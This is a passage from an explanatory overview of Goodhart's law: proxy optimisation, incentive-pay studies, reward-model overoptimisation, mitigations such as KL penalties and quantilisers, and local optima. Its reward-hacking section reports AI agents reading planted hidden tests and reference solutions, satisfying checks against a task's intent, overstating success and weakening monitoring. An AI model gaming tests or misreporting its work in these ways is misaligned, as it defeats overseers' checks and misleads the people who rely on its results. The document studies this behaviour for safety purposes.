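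The same framework puts a value on better measurement. In the example, maximising the proxy yields 4.25 units of goal value, about 2.4 less than the 6.64 of the best possible state. It would therefore be worth giving up as much as 2.4 units to measure and maximise the goal itself. Compared with doing nothing, maximising the proxy loses 1.75 units if the starting state is (3, 3) and gains 0.25 if it is (2, 2).

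All these results describe the state that optimisation approaches in the long run. Predicting how soon it gets there would require assumptions about the optimiser's route and speed, and someone may change the measure long before the damage appears. In the model, the optimiser also causes every change, but a real optimiser may not have enough control to drive a feature to its minimum.

### Proxies that work only nearby

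A partial proxy can be a good guide for a while. Suppose the world in Neth's example starts at (2, 4), which uses all 20 units, so x can increase only if y decreases.

| Happiness x (proxy) | Beauty y | Goal value x + y | Beauty lost per extra unit of happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 0.25 |
| 3.00 | 3.58 | 6.58 | 0.67 |
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 1 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 4 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 | 19 |

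At the start, there is little happiness, and a small gain in it reduces beauty by only a quarter as much. Up to x = 3.32, raising the proxy also raises the goal value. Beyond that point, the loss of beauty outweighs each gain in happiness, so the goal value falls while the proxy keeps rising as before. Neth calls a proxy of this kind "locally valid".

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state when this happens in general. They define the sensitivity of a feature i as

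(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

the goal value gained for each unit of resource spent on it. If the proxy covers the features with the highest sensitivities and weighs them as the goal does, then any sufficiently small step that raises the proxy also raises the goal value. This requires an optimiser that wastes nothing and lowers an unmeasured feature only to pay for a measured one. Without that assumption, the optimiser could wreck an unmeasured feature for a negligible gain, and the proxy might do harm from the first step.

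The sensitivities change as the optimiser works, because most things become less valuable or harder to produce as their quantity grows. If a proxy that covers the most neglected features today succeeds, those features will no longer be the most neglected. Neth considers replacing the proxy or halting when this happens, but both require a way to tell that the goal value has begun to fall.

### Paying for one task among several

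Economists had studied a similar problem thirty years earlier, in the design of pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing, because the tests covered only basic skills. Earlier economic models could not represent this worry because they gave workers a single task, which they could only do more or less of. When a job has several tasks, pay also affects how workers divide their attention.

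Attention here plays the part of the shared resource. Suppose that effort at one task makes effort at another more tiring, and let d be the amount of unmeasured work that a teacher drops for each extra unit of measured work. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the school of one more unit of each. Leaving aside the teacher's dislike of uncertain pay, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

a = B₁ − d·B₂.

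The school should pay what the measured work is worth, minus the value of the work it displaces. Suppose each unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, so d is 0.5. If both kinds are worth 1 per unit, the best rate is 0.5. If the unmeasured work is worth 3, the best rate is −0.5, which means the school should discourage the measured work. A negative rate rarely makes sense in practice because workers can usually lower a score without effort, so the best available choice is to pay nothing for it. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher ones, d is negative and the best rate is above 1.

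Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and annoying. Timely completion is easy to measure, but courtesy, helpful advice and care over detail are not, and in the model the job is worthless without them. A contractor on a fixed fee will willingly do a certain amount of work and divide it as the customer asks. With a bonus for speed, every hour spent on detail costs the contractor money, so the contractor attends only to speed. The best contract therefore contains no bonus, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

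Weakening the incentive depends on the contractor's willingness to do some work without a bonus. A person may still care about the rest of the job when the incentive is weak. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot optimises only the proxy, so scaling down its reward would not change the outcome.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider changing the job. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker on strong incentives and the others to a colleague on a fixed wage, so that a bonus for the measured tasks doesn't draw effort away from the rest. The employer can also let the worker own whatever is hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees pay at most 10% of sales in royalties and keep the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants in the same chain typically receive no explicit performance pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that franchisees can safely have strong incentives because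 they bear the loss in value if they neglect the restaurant.

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, characterises a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. Andrabi and Brown (2025), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity*, restate the model for teachers. Let f list how much each action adds to pupils' learning and g how much it adds to the teacher's pay. In the simplest version, a teacher increases each action by the amount that it pays, so learning changes by

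f · g = |f| |g| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two lists. Distortion is 1 − cos θ. If two actions are equally useful but only one pays, then f = (1, 1), g = (1, 0) and learning rises by 1. The unpaid action stays where it was, because in this version effort at one action does not make another more tiring. Leaving something out then means only a missed gain. Harm requires an action that raises pay and damages learning. If there is a third action with f = −2 and g = 1, the total change is 1 − 2 = −1.

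### Evidence from factories and schools

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) studied 126 workers who packed or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS devices at five firms in Fujian, in south-eastern China. Managers counted each person's output but inspected at most 5% of it for quality, and did not record who had made a faulty item. The researchers hired inspectors to check every item in secret, so they could observe quality while it remained unmeasured for everyone at work.

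Each worker spent one period, usually a day, with a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and another with only a letter of encouragement. Compared with the letter, the bonus raised output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. The effects were much larger at firms that normally paid a flat hourly wage, where output rose by 29.0% and the defect rate by 97.0%. At firms that already paid a piece rate, output rose by only 3.7%, and the change in defects was not statistically significant. The published version, *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018), likewise reports a significant loss of quality only among workers on a flat wage.

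The second result does not mean that piece rates protect quality. Hong and colleagues suggest that piece-rate workers were already producing about as much as they could, so the bonus could do little to raise their output. If so, any sacrifice of quality may have happened before the study began. The firms had also chosen their own pay systems, so other differences between them could have contributed to the result.

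These figures also don't show that the bonus hurt the firms, because Hong and colleagues did not study profit, and a percentage change in a defect rate is hard to judge without the starting level. Suppose 1 item in 100 had been faulty. With the average changes, a worker who used to make 99 sound items and 1 faulty one would now make about 114 sound items and 2 faulty ones. That could benefit a clock factory but be disastrous for a brake manufacturer, whose faulty products can kill people.

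Andrabi and Brown ran a randomised trial of performance pay in 234 private schools in Pakistan. Some teachers received a flat raise of 5%, while others received between 0 and 10%, depending either on their pupils' progress in tests or on a manager's rating. Both kinds of performance pay raised test scores slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations. But teachers paid by test results spent five times as much class time on test preparation, and shouted and punished more. Their pupils reported less love of learning and more often said they wanted to change schools. Basing raises on managers' ratings had a small positive effect on pupils' social and emotional development.

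A manager's rating is also a proxy, but it can reflect things that a test does not cover. Its quality depends on the manager, and Andrabi and Brown could not rule out that ratings by the worst fifth of managers had no effect on pupils. The schools they studied served well-off families, and their managers observed lessons about twice as often as American principals do, so ratings might work less well elsewhere.

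### When the omission does no harm

Maximising a partial proxy is harmless if each additional unit of the measured feature, right up to its maximum, is worth at least as much as whatever it displaces. Neth gives an example in which the goal value is x + 2y, the proxy is y and the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5. Giving up one unit of x always makes room for one unit of y, which is worth twice as much. If neither feature can fall below zero, maximising y leads to (0, 5) and a goal value of 10, the highest possible. The unmeasured feature still falls to its minimum, but here the goal requires that, and Minimal Balance fails, as it should.

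A proxy is also safe if something keeps the unmeasured features from changing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if those features stay fixed, and the proxy weighs the other features the same way the goal does, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in goal value. They concede that holding a large and partly unknown set of features fixed is itself a hard problem.

In workplaces, quality that isn't rewarded can hold up if someone will notice a decline or if the worker has to pay for it. Several earlier studies of incentive pay found little or no loss of quality, and Hong and colleagues attribute this partly to employers being able to see the quality even though they did not pay for it. In one well-known case, a company paid workers for each car windscreen they installed but made them replace faulty ones at their own expense. In another study, the *Journal of Public Economics* paid academics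 to meet a deadline for reviewing papers, and they submitted their reports much sooner. The quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew who they were, did not change, though their reports to the papers' authors, who did not know, became slightly shorter.

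## What training on a proxy shows, and when to stop

In machine learning, researchers can increase the optimisation pressure on a proxy in steps and measure the goal after each one, which nobody could do in Hanoi. Their experiments show when further optimisation starts to make results on the goal worse, and have led to several proposals for stopping before that point.

### A learned stand-in for human judgement

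Developers want a language model to give answers that people judge good, but training takes far more judgements than people can supply. They therefore ask people to compare a limited number of answers in pairs, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a person would choose. The reward model gives each answer a score. In the usual formula, the predicted probability that a person prefers an answer scoring r₁ to one scoring r₂ is

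1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))),

so a lead of 1 point means a probability of 73%, and a lead of 3 points means 95%.

Developers can use these scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the language model repeatedly so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The score is a proxy for people's choices, and those choices are only a proxy for what people want, because people sometimes choose what looks right but isn't. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) describes a simulated claw that learned to hover in front of a ball so that a human observer would think the claw had grasped it. The reward model can also add its own errors. OpenAI built one to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, and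 it happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Language models trained on these scores mentioned goblins more often, and OpenAI used their answers to train further models. By early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT seemed obsessed with goblins.

### Where the gold score turns down

Tracing such a failure takes many measurements, and getting human labels for all of them would be too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model in place of people. It had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and its "gold" score counted as the goal by definition. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, were trained to predict its labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against each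 smaller model while tracking the gold score.

They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of log(p/p₀) over the optimised model's answers, where p is an answer's probability now and p₀ its probability at the start. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 when n is 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gold score R followed

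R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly it bends downwards. Under both formulas, the gold score rises to a peak and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising, so this is a strong Goodhart effect. Under the first formula, the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25, when the developers choose the best of about 1,400 answers. A better reward model that lowered β to 0.16 would raise the peak to 1.56, which the developers would reach by choosing the best of about 47,000 answers.

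Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. β fell smoothly as the reward models grew. More comparisons also helped, though less regularly, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The researchers tried only two sizes of language model. The larger one gained less because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

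They attribute the downturn mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may score longer answers higher even where the extra length no longer helps. They infer this from the shape of the curves, because independent normal errors would slow the rise in the gold score but never reverse it. The gold model is also a reward model and may make some of the same errors as the small ones, so real people's approval could start to fall at a different point.

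*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They also derived a limit for an idealised case in which the true values of the answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ:

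gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence the developers allow, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of M, increasing by about 0.7 when M doubles.

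In the experiments, the peak gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2% for √(log M). Under either formula, each further gain requires multiplying the amount of data.

### Why the true reward turns down

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain the downturn geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They describe a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and every reward function corresponds to a direction in which the reward rises fastest. An optimiser moves in the proxy's direction until it hits a face. It then slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and the true reward may fall along the way.

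Suppose an agent has four hours to divide between two tasks, spending x hours on one and y on the other. The proxy is x and the true reward is x + 2y. The agent starts at (1, 1), where the true reward is 3. It first uses its spare time to raise x to 3, which raises the true reward to 5. After that, every extra hour on the first task has to come from the second, so the agent ends at (4, 0) with a true reward of 4. If the true reward were x + 0.5y instead, it would rise from 1.5 to 3.5 and then to 4. The angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward is 63° in the first case and 27° in the second. In this example, the true reward eventually falls when the angle exceeds 45°.

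Karwowski and colleagues tested proxies that blended the true reward with a random one in small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. This figure depends on the environments and proxies they chose, so it does not estimate how often this happens in real systems.

They also derived a stopping rule for a designer who knows that the angle is at most θ. The optimiser must stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. In the example, the gain is 1 at first and 0.71 along the face. With θ = 63°, the threshold is 0.89, so the optimiser stops at (3, 1), where x + 2y peaks. But if the true reward is x + 0.5y and the designer still allows for an angle of 63°, the optimiser stops at the same point and misses the last 0.5 of true reward.

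The rule prevented a downturn in every experiment, but it reduced the reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the environment. The guarantee does not hold if the true angle is larger than θ.

### What counts as reward hacking

A policy trained past its peak true reward may still be better than the one it started from. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the term "reward hacking" only when optimising a proxy leads to a lower true reward than a base policy earns, such as ordinary human driving. They also require the proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Their definition therefore excludes proxies that were never any good and mediocre results that are no worse than the base policy's.

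One of their examples is a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The goal is a short total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed, which goes with shorter commutes when people drive normally. When trained to optimise speed, the self-driving cars learned to block the slip roads, so that motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Total commuting time was about 25 times as long as under the base policy.

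In tests of current language models, the term has a broader meaning, which is satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. By this definition, an agent can hack a task even if it does better work than the base policy.

### Rates in current models

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) gave 89 programming tasks to agents, which are language models that write and run code. They planted a folder containing the reference solution and the hidden tests in each task, and automatically recorded whether an agent opened those files. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of its runs, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions lowered the rate to 15.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25.0% for GLM-5.2, but Gemini's rose to 59.8%. When the prompt explicitly forbade reading the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol never did,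 but Gemini still did in 16.3% of its runs.

Opening the files isn't always dishonest. The note in the folder explains what they are for but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run where the prompt included no warning, Claude Opus 5 reported having read them and offered to redo the task. On the other hand, the count excludes any hack that doesn't involve the folder.

Hacking rates also vary greatly with the task. Roth and colleagues gave four of their models two other tests. In one, the automated checks contradicted the written instructions, and the models satisfied the checks in 78% to 100% of cases. In the other, they hacked at most 2% of the time. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four in the tasks with the planted folder and least often in those with contradictory checks, so a single rate is a poor summary of a model's behaviour.

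*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate of taking them, 20.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 the highest, 76.1%. A prompt stressing valid methods lowered the average by only 6 percentage points. Evidence from outside tests is more limited, but Rogero cites an August 2026 study by the research organisation Transluce that found severe cases of overstated success or weakened monitoring in nearly 2% of real coding transcripts.

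Training on a proxy appears to contribute to this behaviour. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four older models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. They used eight settings, including one in which a sales assistant could reach its quota by logging an invalid sale. All four models exploited flaws in the tasks more often after this training, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding tasks and 43% in other tasks. Some of the increase reflects greater ability, because the models sometimes made too little progress before the reinforcement learning to exploit anything.

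Whether more capable models hack more often is unclear. Rogero cites a report by the software company Cursor that found they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models, and another benchmark that found the opposite.

### Stopping early

Engineers already stop training early to prevent overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. They usually set some examples aside, test the model on them at intervals and stop when the results get worse. Gao and colleagues note that overfitting can be seen as a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy.

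This works because the examples set aside resemble the cases the engineers care about. Comparisons set aside from a reward model's training data are less useful because they involve answers the language model gave before optimisation. The reward model may predict those comparisons well but still misjudge the unusual answers that optimisation produces, so finding the peak requires new judgements of the optimised answers.

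### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had much the same effect as stopping early. The gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

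Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose ordinary answers score about 0, but one answer in a million scores 1,000 because of an error. If training raises the probability of that answer to 1%, the average proxy score rises by 10. The KL divergence is only 0.08, less than half the 0.19 produced by choosing the better of two answers. The other 99% of answers are as good as before, so the goal has hardly improved. With heavy-tailed errors, there are always rarer answers with much higher scores, so the average proxy score can rise without limit while the divergence stays close to zero. With normally distributed errors, a one-in-a-million answer would score only about 5 standard deviations above the average, and raising its probability to 1% would raise the average by about 0.05 standard deviations.

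Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average of p/p₀ over the optimised policy's behaviour, minus 1. Because it uses the ratio itself where the KL divergence uses the logarithm, it reacts far more strongly when something rare becomes common. It is about 100 for the one-in-a-million answer, compared with 0.33 for choosing the better of two. They prove that

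true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)),

where each gain is relative to the base policy, in standard deviations under that policy. Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 1.6. If χ² is 4, the true reward has risen by at least (1.6 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 9, the lower limit is −0.25 and no longer rules out a loss.

The divergence in this formula compares the situations that a policy leads to as well as its individual actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, slightly lower insulin doses added up to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the resulting situations improved on the base policy, while penalising changes in the doses did not. In the language-model experiment, unpenalised training lowered the true reward from 16.4 to 9.2, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.9. But Laidlaw and colleagues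 report each penalty at its best strength, which they could identify only because they had the true reward.

### Quantilisers and ensembles

A quantiliser, which Taylor proposed in 2016, ranks a trusted policy's actions by proxy score and then picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by how often the trusted policy would take them. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected amount of any harm that is never negative is at most 1/q times what the trusted policy would cause. With q = 10%, an answer that the trusted policy gives one time in a million could become no more common than one in 100,000.

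The trade-off appears in the earlier example, where a language model has three possible answers and a rare bad one has the highest proxy score.

| Top fraction q | Chance of the bad answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.70 |
| 2% | 100% | 0.40 |

Picking from the top half does better than best-of-n sampling with four answers, which gave an average quality of 0.84. But the designer has to choose q without knowing how common the bad answers are. The bound also depends on how safe the trusted policy is. If that policy causes a disaster one time in a thousand, a quantiliser with q = 1% could do so one time in ten.

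An ensemble combines several reward models, for instance by averaging their scores. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates, averaging four proxies with independent errors would raise the winner's average goal value from 2.3 to 2.9. If the four proxies shared half of their error variance, the value would rise only to 2.5, and if they shared all their errors, it would not rise at all. Neth similarly objects that even a set of proxies can leave out features that nobody can measure.

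### Changing the proxy, and noticing when to

Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and replace the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated the possible benefit but did not test it. If the same total distance d is split into k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, the gold score ends up β d log k higher than with a single reward model. They assume that α and β are the same at every stage, and they expect the calculation to fail when the stages become very short.

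Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a stronger result for their model of partial proxies, assuming compactness. Optimisation reaches the best possible state if the proxy always includes the features that yield the most and the least goal value per unit of resource, and all other features stay fixed. The optimiser then shifts resources from where they do the least good to where they do the most. Neth objects that finding these features requires measuring the goal, and that people who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

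Neth's own, less demanding suggestion is to optimise the best available proxy, stop when things get worse, and then look for a better proxy. This only requires noticing whether the goal is rising or falling, but even that can be difficult. The damage may appear late or have a cause other than the proxy, as the growing number of pigs at Fort Benning probably did.

Some of the other methods work without monitoring the goal during training, but they require knowing something about it beforehand. Karwowski and colleagues' rule needs a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee needs the correlation between the two, and a quantiliser needs a policy that is already safe enough.

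When people can check results directly, their chance of finding a bad one depends on which ones they check. In the example with three answers, a sample of ten ordinary answers has an 18% chance of including a bad one. If each of the ten is the highest-scoring of twenty answers, the chance is 98%, though the inspector still has to recognise a bad answer.

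## Local optimisation: the next step and the separate part

A process that stops as soon as results get worse can miss a much better state, because the way there sometimes leads through worse ones. Local optimisation in this sense means improving the next step without regard to the longer path. In the other sense, each part of a system improves its own results without regard to the whole. Both can go wrong even when every measurement is accurate.

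### A restaurant with three choices

Suppose a restaurant owner must choose between waiters and a counter, between a long menu and a short one, and between chairs and stools. The owner changes one thing at a time and keeps each change only if weekly profit goes up.

| Service | Menu | Seating | Weekly profit | Profit after the best single change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiters | Long | Chairs | $6,000 | No change helps |
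| Counter | Long | Chairs | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Waiters | Short | Chairs | $5,200 | $6,000 |
| Waiters | Long | Stools | $4,500 | $6,000 |
| Counter | Short | Chairs | $5,800 | $8,000 |
| Counter | Long | Stools | $4,800 | $8,000 |
| Waiters | Short | Stools | $4,700 | $8,000 |
| Counter | Short | Stools | $8,000 | No change helps |

The restaurant earns $6,000 with waiters, a long menu and chairs. Changing any one or two of these would lower its earnings, but changing all three, to become a lunch counter with a short menu and stools, would raise them to $8,000. The restaurant is at a local optimum, a state that no small change improves although a distant state is better.

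If the owner always makes the most profitable single change, four of the eight starting points lead to $6,000 and four to $8,000. The order in which the owner tries changes can matter too. In a restaurant with a counter, a long menu and chairs, the best single change is to bring back the waiters. But an owner who tried the short menu first would see profit rise from $5,000 to $5,800, keep the short menu, and go on to reach $8,000.

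The owner measures profit exactly, but uses the immediate gain as a faulty proxy for the profit the restaurant could eventually reach. Since the owner keeps only changes that raise profit, profit cannot end up below its starting level while the market stays the same, so the Goodhart effect here is weak.

### Why interdependent parts create many peaks

Biologists picture such possibilities as a landscape, with similar states close together and better ones higher up, so that each local optimum is a peak. In the NK model, developed by the biologist Stuart Kauffman, a system has N parts, each in one of two states. Its performance is the average of N contributions,

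F = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N,

where each part's contribution depends on its own state and on the states of K other parts. The modeller draws the contributions at random.

If K is zero, changing one part affects only that part's contribution. The best state for each part is then the same whatever the others do, so there is a single peak, and local search always finds it, as Granha, de Oliveira and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive workforce exploration in complex productivity landscapes*. When K is larger, the best state for one part depends on the others. In a restaurant with chairs, for example, a short menu raises profit if there is a counter and lowers it if there are waiters.

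Sometimes no arrangement can suit every part. Kauffman and Levin (1987) illustrate this with a model of magnets in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, but the same conflict can arise between offices. Suppose four offices in a ring each choose between two software systems. In three of the neighbouring pairs, the two offices need to use the same system, and in the fourth they need to use different ones. Satisfying the first three pairs puts all four offices on the same system, which fails the fourth pair. Half of the 16 possible arrangements satisfy three pairs, and none satisfies all four. Large systems tend to have many peaks because they can contain many such conflicts and many different compromises between them.

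Kauffman and Levin count the peaks in the extreme case where each state's performance is random and unrelated to that of its neighbours. A state with N neighbours is a peak if it is the best of those N + 1 states, which has a probability of 1/(N + 1). The expected number of peaks is therefore

2^N / (N + 1).

That gives 2 peaks for three decisions, as in the restaurant example, and about 50,000 for twenty. Climbs on such a landscape are short. If each state has 1,000 neighbours, a process that starts from the worst state and takes the first improvement it finds will stop after an average of at most about 10 steps. One that always takes the best available improvement averages fewer than 2 steps, though it doesn't necessarily stop at a lower peak.

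Kauffman and Levin also found that in many kinds of system, the peaks within reach get closer to the average state's score as the system becomes more complex. If every part depends on every other, and each part's contribution is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average state scores 0.5 however many parts there are. The average peak scores about 0.65 with 10 parts but only about 0.57 with 100, because high and low contributions increasingly cancel out. Much better states exist, but a process that moves one step at a time will rarely find them.

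A random landscape is only a baseline. Kauffman and Levin expect most real landscapes to be smoother, but some are close to random. *Rethinking Performance Analysis for Configurable Software Systems* (2024) examined how the performance of software varies with its settings. Local optima were about as common as in an NK model with 20 parts that all depend on one another, where about 4.4% of states are peaks. Performance was weakly correlated even between configurations that differed in only one setting.

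### Getting off a peak

Larger steps leave fewer places to get stuck. With twenty decisions on a random landscape, allowing up to two changes at once reduces the expected number of peaks from about 50,000 to about 5,000, but raises the number of alternatives to check at each step from 20 to 210. Spare money or time can also help by making a temporary loss bearable.

A company's history may determine which peak it reaches. Levinthal (1997) simulated organisations in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* and found that an organisation's form at its founding had a lasting effect on its later form, because it influenced which peak the organisation climbed. When the environment changed, organisations with tightly interdependent parts often failed, and survival was strongly associated with successful reorientation. Organisations with loosely connected parts could adapt through small changes.

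In *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, Almirall and Tucci (2026) modelled 100 firms, each with 48 yes-or-no decisions. A firm first tried changing one decision, and could borrow from other firms only when no such change helped. Borrowing a group of decisions is a larger step, but it reduces the differences between firms that make borrowing valuable. Copying the best visible firm reduced those differences by 0.140 on the model's scale, compared with 0.060 when firms chose from a shared list of practices after checking which suited them.

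Halfway through the simulation, Almirall and Tucci redrew the payoffs. When they redrew all of them, between 98% and 100% of firms were no longer on a peak and could improve again. On average, disruption raised the best result in industries with similar firms and lowered it in diverse ones, which had more useful shared knowledge to lose. The diverse industries still finished ahead. Even after a complete change, fewer than one in twelve shared practices dropped off the list. A practice stayed there as long as leading firms had it in common, so it can remain popular after it has stopped being useful.

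### A faster station and a longer queue

In the other kind of local optimisation, a part can keep improving while the whole gains nothing. Suppose a production line has three stations in sequence, which can handle 10, 6 and 9 units an hour. The line produces 6 units an hour because the second station limits its output. The first station sends the second 10 units an hour, so the queue between them grows by 4 units an hour.

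The first station's manager now buys a faster machine, which raises the station's rate from 10 units an hour to 14. The station's output rises by 40%, but the line still produces 6 units an hour. The queue grows by 8 units an hour instead of 4, so after an eight-hour shift it contains 64 units instead of 32. The factory has to pay for the machine, the extra unfinished goods and the space to store them.

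The first station serves the factory best by making only 6 units an hour. That is 43% of its capacity, which would look bad if head office judged stations by how much of their capacity they use. Speeding up the third station would not increase output, since it already stands idle a third of the time. Only speeding up the second station would, and only up to 9 units an hour, when the third becomes the limit.

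Both kinds of local optimisation can occur together. Suppose the second and third stations can each handle 6 units an hour. Speeding up either one alone leaves output at 6, so a manager who keeps only changes that raise output immediately will reject both changes, even though speeding up both stations to 9 would raise output by half.

### Chains of proxies in a hierarchy

Large organisations divide their goals as well as their work. John and colleagues give the example of a company that wants profit and judges its sales department by revenue. The department judges its staff by the number of telephone calls they make. Each level's proxy becomes the goal of the level below. Staff can then make more calls by keeping each one short, even if longer calls would sell more. This meets their target but lowers the department's revenue and the company's profit.

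Each link can weaken the connection between calls and profit even if nobody games it. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between calls and revenue and also 0.8 between revenue and profit, and calls affect profit only through revenue. If these relationships are linear, the correlation between calls and profit is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. One more link of the same strength would lower it to 0.51.

Companies use such chains because a salesperson may not know how to raise the company's profit but does know how to make a call. A nearby, personal and fairly certain reward also motivates people more than a distant share in the company's success. John and colleagues cite work on "parochial" indicators, which a department measures for itself and which relate only imperfectly to wider business results. At one large bank, a scheme that rewarded branch managers for customer satisfaction soon rewarded some of the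 most unprofitable branches. A branch may please customers with services that cost more than they earn. The case shows that a branch can satisfy customers and still be unprofitable, but not that the scheme caused the losses, since those branches may have been unprofitable before.

### Small rewards in a single mind

A person can drift towards the nearest reward even without a manager. If someone is helping a friend think through a problem, and the friend snaps her fingers at each useful remark, the helper may soon be trying to earn snaps instead of thinking about the problem. Travellers say they want legroom and punctual flights, but booking sites often list flights by price, and many people take the cheapest. Airlines then have a reason to move costs from the ticket price into fees. Not all of this is drift, though, since some travellers care most about price.

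*Goodhart's Imperius*, an essay based on a class taught around 2017 at workshops of the Center for Applied Rationality, proposes a mechanism. Its central claim is that a very small reward or punishment can shape behaviour if it comes quickly enough. A standard formula for the effect of delay is

V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is the size of the reward, D the delay and k a measure of impatience. If k is 1 per minute, an immediate reward of size 1 has a value of 1, while a reward of size 20 that comes an hour later has a value of only 0.33.

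In the formula, V never exceeds A, so shortening the delay cannot give a tiny reward any desired strength. The essay claims that it can, but concedes that this isn't literally true. If it were, the click that a trainer uses to reward a dog for rolling over would instead reinforce the dog's last blink before the sound.

The essay's main example is a person who wants to lose weight and decides to use the bathroom scale every day. High readings are unpleasant, and soon just glancing at the scale brings a twinge of discomfort. Because the twinge immediately follows the glance, it discourages looking, and eventually the person stops noticing the scale. The person now sees fewer unpleasant readings but weighs as much as before. The essay suggests that the brain does this constantly, by learning to reward whatever has usually come before success.

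*Goodhart's Imperius* labels itself partly speculative. It gives each of its four claims a probability of 70%, multiplies them together, and halves the result for general scepticism, which leaves a 12% chance that the whole account is true. The arithmetic is correct, but the 70% figures and the halving are guesses. One reader replied with an anecdote that fits the account. After often running late, they glanced at their watch and swore before working out the time, then realised they weren't late.

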